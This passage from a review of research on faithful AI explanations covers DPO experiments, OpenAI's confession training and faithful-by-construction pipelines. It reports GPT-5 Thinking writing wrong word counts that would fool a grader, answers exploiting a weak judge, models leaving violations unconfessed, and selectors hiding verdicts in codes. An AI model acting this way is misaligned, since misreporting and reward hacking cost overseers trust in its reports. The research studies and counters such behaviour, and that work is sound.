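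DPO with the first rule had a more mixed effect. Among majority answers with the larger reward model, stereotypical pronouns fell from 69.4 to 63.3 percent, and admissions rose from 7.2 to 19.0 percent. One possible reason is that a response gains little by leaving out the admission once the warning has been added. On the math problems, however, less than 1 percent of majority answers came with an admission under every reward.

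Following the instruction can also make answers less accurate. After training with the second rule, one of Llama's answers to the tablet problem was 90 minutes, which no longer matched the book's solution but was wrong. The researchers wanted this loss of accuracy, because the book's solution was the accidental leak in this setting. The explanation was still poor, with muddled arithmetic that did not lead to a clear answer.

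A changed answer is also imperfect evidence that the cue mattered. During training, the researchers compared each response with just one sampled response to the prompt without the cue, so some answers would have differed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should treat models' sensitivity to wording as a separate source of variation, since even adding "Please answer this question" can lower their accuracy. Some warnings may therefore have been false alarms. The warnings were still informative, because adding the warning to every response was largely ineffective.

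The method also requires someone to know in advance which cue to remove. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having language models search prompts for a list of protected features and rewrite them. They tested only two controlled settings, although results were similar with a smaller Llama model. In a preliminary test of transfer from math to software questions, the second rule reduced Llama's reliance on provided solutions by about 2 points in three of four comparisons and had no effect in the fourth.

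### Rewarding a confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method meant to remove the incentive to hide violations by scoring the answer and the confession separately. The model first answers the user and is then asked, in a further message, for a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty, so admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer.

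In one example, a user asked the model in the experiment, GPT-5 Thinking, for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and a grader who trusted them would have been fooled. In its confession, the model reported that it had tried to meet the requirement and failed.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare rewarding confessions to running an anonymous tip line. The model can collect a reward for reporting its own bad behavior and keep what it earned from that behavior. The researchers hypothesize that this will make confessions as honest as possible.

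OpenAI reports that, averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model had a 4.4 percent probability of breaking an instruction and not confessing. This figure appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, and 44 percent if it did so in a tenth of them.

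In a second experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a judge that was easy to fool, for both the answers and the confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the judge's weaknesses, so their scores from that judge rose while their scores from a stronger evaluator fell. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because giving an honest account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that gets past the judge.

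This makes sense when the violation is visible in the response, as with a wrong word count, because both the judge and the model can count the words. The outcome is less clear with the dental assistant. The judge would see the same text an ordinary reward model sees, and the model might sincerely report that it had avoided stereotypes. Removing the incentive to hide an influence doesn't help a model report one it cannot detect. OpenAI says nearly all the missed confessions occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake.

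Confessions are also narrower than most self-explanations because they cover only whether a response broke the instructions. To see how the model reached that response, OpenAI suggests looking at the chain of thought. Confessions are meant to expose bad behavior, not prevent it, so training models to produce them is a form of explanation training. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and says it used relatively little compute and data. The same model writes both the answers and the confessions, so training on confessions could still change the answers even though the two are rewarded separately.

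### Whether the conflict is necessary

Plausibility and faithfulness must conflict when readers would reject a model's real reason. If Llama chose "she" because of the word "assistant", an accurate explanation won't convince someone who asked for an answer free of stereotypes. Even with a better judge, the conflict disappears only if the model stops relying on the stereotype. Similarly, a model swayed by an odd adverb can't give an explanation that is both accurate and sensible.

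When a model reaches its answer for good reasons, the same explanation can be both faithful and convincing. Training can still create a conflict between the two by giving a higher reward to a different argument that sounds better. MARIO does this because it rewards the strongest argument for the correct answer, regardless of how the model reached it.

The math book experiment shows that the reward can also depend on the instructions. When Ferreira and colleagues removed the instruction not to use the solutions, correct responses scored highly whether or not they admitted using them. The reward model penalized admissions only when they revealed a broken rule. This also helps explain why reinforcement learning did not stop Turpin and colleagues' model from admitting that it followed cues, since those admissions did not lower its reward.

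Mayne and colleagues' results for released models show that ordinary training has not made explanations useless. Siegel and colleagues compared 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure they used. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend among Qwen3 models but no clear relationship with size among proprietary ones. Both studies compared finished models, so they can't show whether preference training made any of them more or less faithful.

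The experiments of 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have measured how convincing people find a model's explanations before and after it is trained to be faithful. Doi and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. The closest evidence is from 2020, when Hase and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of shared wording, to compare their models' explanations with ones written by people. With the more stable of their two training algorithms, BLEU fell in all four comparisons, for instance from 19.5 to 16.7 on SNLI. This is only a rough indication, because an explanation can share fewer words with a person's and still be just as convincing.

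The missing measurement matters because developers may apply preference training after teaching a model to explain itself. After Hase and Potts's training, for example, gpt-oss-120b admitted that it had changed its verdict on the donut to agree with the user. Many people would probably prefer a response without that admission. Ferreira and colleagues warn that later training without checks on faithfulness could undo earlier gains.

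## Pipelines in which the answer is computed from the explanation

A model that has learned to explain itself accurately can lose that ability in later training. Some researchers avoid this risk by building a system that computes the answer from the explanation. For example, if the explanation is six words from a review and the classifier receives only those words, it has no access to the rest, and further training won't change that. Researchers call such explanations faithful by construction.

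Computing the answer from the explanation goes further than behavior training because it replaces the original model's way of answering. The explanation describes the new system and may not describe the original model at all. Pipeline designs differ in what information each step receives.

| Design | Input for the explanation | Input for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word selection | The whole text | Only the selected words |
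| Question decomposition | The original question, then each sub-question alone | The original question and the answers to the sub-questions |
| Translation into a program | The whole problem | Only the program |
| Trained dependence | The question | The question and the reasoning |
| Concept bottleneck | The whole text | Only the concept scores |

In question decomposition and trained dependence, the answering step still receives the question and could ignore the explanation, so neither method strictly guarantees that the answer depends on the explanation. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but don't show what current models can do.

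### Classifiers that see only selected words

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) applied two networks to beer reviews. The selector picks words from a review, and the predictor reads only those words and predicts the reviewer's rating for appearance, smell or palate. For a five-star appearance rating, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

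The training data don't show which words to select. The two networks learn together by reducing a single cost:

cost = squared error of the rating + λ₁ × selected words + λ₂ × switches

A switch is a point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. In this experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₂, the penalty per switch, to twice λ₁, the penalty per selected word. Six adjacent words in the middle of a review have two switches, so they add 6λ₁ + 4λ₁ = 10λ₁ to the total penalty. Six scattered words have 12 switches and add 30λ₁. The penalty therefore favors short phrases.

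The selector kept between 7 and 14 percent of the words. For appearance, 96.3 percent of the words it kept came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for a network that weighted every word instead of selecting some. The figures were 95.1 and 88.4 percent for smell, and 80.2 and 65.3 percent for palate.

However, these figures measure plausibility, because they compare the selection with what a person would choose. A beer's ratings for qualities such as smell and appearance tend to be correlated, so Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the correlation was weaker. With ordinary reviews, the selector might have picked praise for the smell to predict the appearance rating. That selection would have looked wrong to a person, but the predictor would still have relied on it.

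Training two networks together was also unreliable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) ran a version of the method on short sentences labeled positive or negative, and its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five runs. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately.

1. A first model learns the task from full texts. The researchers then score how important each word was to it.
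2. They keep the words or the passage with the highest scores, and discard the rest.
3. A second model learns the task from these extracts alone and gives the final answer.

The table shows average F1 scores for the best version of each method.

| | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
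| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost very little performance on film reviews, which average 728 words and tend to repeat their verdict. It lost the most on single sentences, where 20 percent of the text is only about three words. In a later test in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), FRESH scored slightly higher than a full-text model on Yelp reviews, at 97.1 versus 96.9, although the result depended on how the researchers measured importance.

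The guarantee covers only the second model, so the importance scores don't have to describe the first model accurately. FRESH can therefore replace an existing classifier with one whose input is known, but it can't explain the existing classifier.

### Answers encoded in the selection

Knowing a classifier's input doesn't always reveal why it gave an answer. A selector could read a whole review, determine whether it is positive or negative, and select the word "the" if it is positive or "a" if it is negative. A predictor trained alongside it will learn this code and predict every rating correctly. For a positive review, the explanation that the predictor relied only on "the" is then true but useless, because the selector made the decision.

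The usual training objective doesn't prevent this. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the two networks as working together to make the predictor's answer accurate. A preference for short, unbroken selections doesn't help either, since a single word is enough for the code. The giveaway is also harder for a reader to recognize than in the T5 explanations, because it lies in which words are selected rather than in what they say.

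FRESH removes the incentive to develop a code, because its selection step is not rewarded when the second model succeeds. But the first model still reads the whole input. Suppose a review praises the acting and condemns the plot. If the first model decides the review is negative, its importance scores may favor the words about the plot, and the second model will see only those. The extract shows what the second model read, but not why the plot counted for more than the acting. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily say why their system selected a particular extract, or how the classifier uses it.

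One way to detect a code is to ask people to classify the extracts, since they could only guess from "the" or "a". Jain and colleagues ran such a test to see how plausible their extracts were. People classified 92 percent of film reviews correctly from unbroken FRESH extracts, and 99 percent from extracts that other people had chosen. On reading comprehension, the figures were 69 and 87 percent. The FRESH extracts contained real evidence, but so did passages chosen at random, which gave 84 percent on film reviews and 65 percent on reading comprehension. The test also can't detect the problem with the mixed review, because a person who sees only the words about the plot will call the review negative too.

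### Sub-questions in separate sessions

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to reasoning. They changed only the prompts given to an early Claude model. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

1. The model breaks the question into sub-questions, here when each band formed.
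2. It answers each sub-question in a new session that doesn't contain the original question. The answers are 1996 and 2004.
3. If some sub-questions depend on earlier answers, the model fills these in and repeats the second step.
4. In a last session, the model receives the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers, and concludes that The Shins formed first.

A wrong suggestion in the user's original question shouldn't affect the second step unless a sub-question repeats it. For comparison, the researchers also had the model write and answer its sub-questions in one session. They tested 1,200 questions from four datasets.

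| Percent | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one session | Sub-questions, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate sessions made the answers depend more on the reasoning and less on the user, but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7 percent the model reached without reasoning.

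The middle column shows why it is not enough for the answer to depend on the reasoning. When the model answered sub-questions in one session, a mistake in the reasoning changed the answer three times as often as with an ordinary chain of thought. Yet the user's suggestion did even more damage, and the researchers never saw the model mention it. The answer can depend on the written steps even when those steps omit something that influenced them.

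Even separate sessions left a loss of 9.2 points. The model still sees the original question when it chooses the sub-questions and when it combines the answers, so the suggestion can affect either step. The method also fails when a sub-question makes no sense on its own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrote such questions and then repeated them instead of fixing them. They suggest that training a model to decompose questions might reduce the accuracy loss.

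### Translating a problem into a program

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) introduced a design in which the language model only translates the problem into a program. A solver, which is ordinary software, then runs the program to compute the answer.

Take Ferreira and colleagues' problem about Roy, who has five tablets to take 15 minutes apart. To work out how long they last, the model could write this program:

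| Line of the program | Value |
|---|---|
| tablets = 5 | 5 |
| minutes_between = 15 | 15 |
| waits = tablets − 1 (Roy takes the first one immediately) | 4 |
| answer = waits × minutes_between | 60 |

The solver returns 60. A reader who has the program can predict its result for any other numbers. For example, it would return 7 × 10 = 70 for eight tablets with ten minutes between them. A chain of thought doesn't offer this certainty, because a model can write out a calculation and then give an answer that doesn't match it.

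This holds even if the program is wrong. If the model had multiplied 5 by 15, the solver would have returned 75, and the program would accurately explain the mistake. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, states the guarantee more narrowly, saying that the reasoning is faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. This mixes faithfulness with correctness, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate.

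A more serious gap is in the translation. Suppose the translator subtracted one tablet only because the prompt contained the math book's solution, which is how Llama reached 60. The program would show exactly how the solver got 60, but not why the translator wrote the third line. A reader could predict the program's output for eight tablets, but not that the whole system would answer 75 without the book.

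Lyu and colleagues sampled several outputs and took the most common answer. This set new records on 7 of 10 datasets among methods that put only a few examples in the prompt. But voting makes it less clear which program explains the result, because two programs can reach the same answer in different ways.

The design works best on problems with an obvious formal version. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists three weaknesses of solver-based methods. Small translation errors can ruin the result, translation can lose information the problem needs, and the solver's search can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity. Many everyday questions have no obvious formal version. One example in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) is whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good. A program can list facts about the plant, but a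 strict solver can't make the loose judgments that connect those facts to taste.

The method proposed there, first introduced in *FLARE* (2024), does not use a solver. The language model writes a plan and a program, then writes out what running the program would produce. The 2025 work reports that FLARE did better than ordinary chains of thought, Lyu and colleagues' method and Logic-LM on 7 of 9 question-answering datasets and 2 of 3 logic datasets. But a model that simulates a solver can depart from the program, so faithfulness is no longer guaranteed and has to be measured, as it does for a chain of thought. *FLARE* measures how closely the simulated run follows the program, and finds that answers tend to be more accurate when it follows closely.

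### Training a model to depend on its reasoning

FRODO, from *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), keeps the reasoning in ordinary language and trains the answering step to use it. The researchers first tested how much existing models used the reasoning they were given. In one example, the question is whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. The correct reasoning is that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan is the Roman god of fire. The researchers replaced this with reasoning about Neptune, who is also a god of the sea. A model that relies on the reasoning it is given should change its answer from no to yes.

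When given altered reasoning steps, GPT-4 changed its answer only about 30 percent of the time. This isn't always a fault, since on math problems it often recognized the altered steps as wrong and continued correctly.

Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning. When they swapped in wrong reasoning on StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 24.5 points for Llama 2 7B but only 8.4 points for its chat version, which had been trained on human feedback. On grade-school math, the drops were 27.5 and 1.4 points. But ChatGPT, which was also trained on human feedback, lost 57.8 points on the math problems, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

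FRODO uses two small models. The first learns to write correct reasoning through DPO, with wrong or irrelevant reasoning as the rejected examples. The second receives the question and the reasoning, and learns to answer by reducing a weighted sum of three losses:

- L₁ = −ln p(correct answer, given the correct reasoning)
- L₂ = −ln p(wrong answer, given reasoning that leads to it)
- L₃ = max(0, 1 − (s₁ − s₂))

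s₁ is the model's score for the correct answer after the correct reasoning, and s₂ is its score for the same answer after the wrong reasoning. If s₁ is 2.0 and s₂ is 1.6, L₃ is 0.6. L₃ is 0 when the gap, s₁ − s₂, is at least 1. The paper prints a plus sign before the gap, presumably by mistake, because that would train the model to narrow it.

The second loss trains the model to give a wrong answer when the reasoning is wrong. This is a very direct form of behavior training, but a model that always follows its reasoning can't correct a mistake in it.

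The table compares FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning, both with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model. Dependence is how many points accuracy falls when wrong reasoning replaces correct reasoning.

| Ordinary → FRODO | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percent | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 |
| Dependence, in points | 32.2 → 39.9 | 29.2 → 31.2 |

Accuracy rose far more than dependence did. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always followed clear reasoning would have a dependence close to 100, so even after training the model often gave the same answer regardless of the reasoning. Some of the dependence may also come from copying, since Paul and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions the reasoning often contained the answer and the ordinary model learned to repeat it.

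### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck uses a list of scores as the explanation, instead of words or a program. The model first rates a text on concepts people can understand, then computes its answer from those ratings. For example, a film review might score 0.8 for "witty dialogue", which has a weight of 1.5, and 0.6 for "slow pacing", which has a weight of −1.0. The total for a positive verdict is then 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the reader can see exactly how much each concept contributed.

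Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such classifiers from small language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. ChatGPT listed concepts for each possible answer, for a total of 208 to 476 per dataset. A separate program estimated how well each concept matched each training text, and the model learned to reproduce these estimates. A weighted sum of the model's estimates then gave the answer, with a penalty in training that kept most weights at zero.

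| Accuracy, in percent | SST2 | Yelp | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Earlier bottleneck methods | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| New bottleneck, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| New bottleneck, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

The corrected version matches the ordinary model's accuracy, and Sun and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. But the correction uses the correct label for each training review. If the label is negative, the correction sets the score of every concept on the positive list to zero. A negative review that describes the dialogue as witty therefore gets a zero for "witty dialogue". To reproduce that zero, the model has to work out the verdict first and then adjust the concept score to fit it.

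This is another form of the selector's code, because the concept scores can encode the verdict as well as the concepts. Without the correction, the new method was less accurate than the earlier ones on three of the four datasets, although the paper's text says it did significantly better. People rated the method's explanations 1.5 times as highly as those of earlier methods. One of the rating tasks showed them the texts with the highest scores for a concept. That task would include reviews that praise the dialogue, which would look right, but never the harsh review.

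The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a strict bottleneck can also discard information the task needs. Some newer designs therefore add a second channel for information that the named concepts miss. Others learn their concepts during training, as in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which places them at several layers of the network. This avoids the need for a predefined list, but someone then has to work out what each learned concept means.

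The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that generates text instead of only classifying it (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). The developers assembled more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Just before the model chooses its next words, a concept layer splits each word's score into contributions that add up exactly to that score. Users can suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

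The developers report from their own tests that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding concepts stayed roughly constant as models grew, and the share of each prediction that passed through the concepts increased. The rest passes through unnamed parts of the model, so although the sum is exact, a reader can understand only the named part. The sum also doesn't explain why the model gave a passage a high score for a concept.

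### Where a partial guarantee helps

A guarantee for one step still reduces what people have to check. In the example of Roy's tablets, nobody needs to verify the arithmetic, and anyone can see that the third line is right by comparing it with the problem. It hardly matters whether the line came from a math book, unless the aim is to find out what the model can do without one.

This defense requires a correct translation to compare with. A program that scores loan applicants may have many reasonable ways to weight income against age, and choosing between them is the decision that needs explaining. A translator that writes a new program for each applicant could set the weights to suit a verdict it had already reached. A bank could prevent this by fixing one program in advance and applying it to everyone. An applicant's gender then couldn't affect the calculation unless the program used it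 or something related to it. But the bank could no longer adapt the rule to unusual cases, which is much of the reason for using a language model.

Researchers can also apply the tests from the training experiments to the step that the guarantee doesn't cover. They could remove the math book and see whether the translator writes a different program, as Ferreira and colleagues did with Llama's answers. They could also reward the translator for disclosing the difference. Explanation training would then be needed again, but for a smaller part of the system.

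Pipelines work well for arithmetic and logic problems, factual questions that can be split into simpler ones, and questions about long documents that can be answered from a few passages. They work much less well for moral judgments and open-ended conversation, because few people could say in advance which facts or concepts the answer should depend on.
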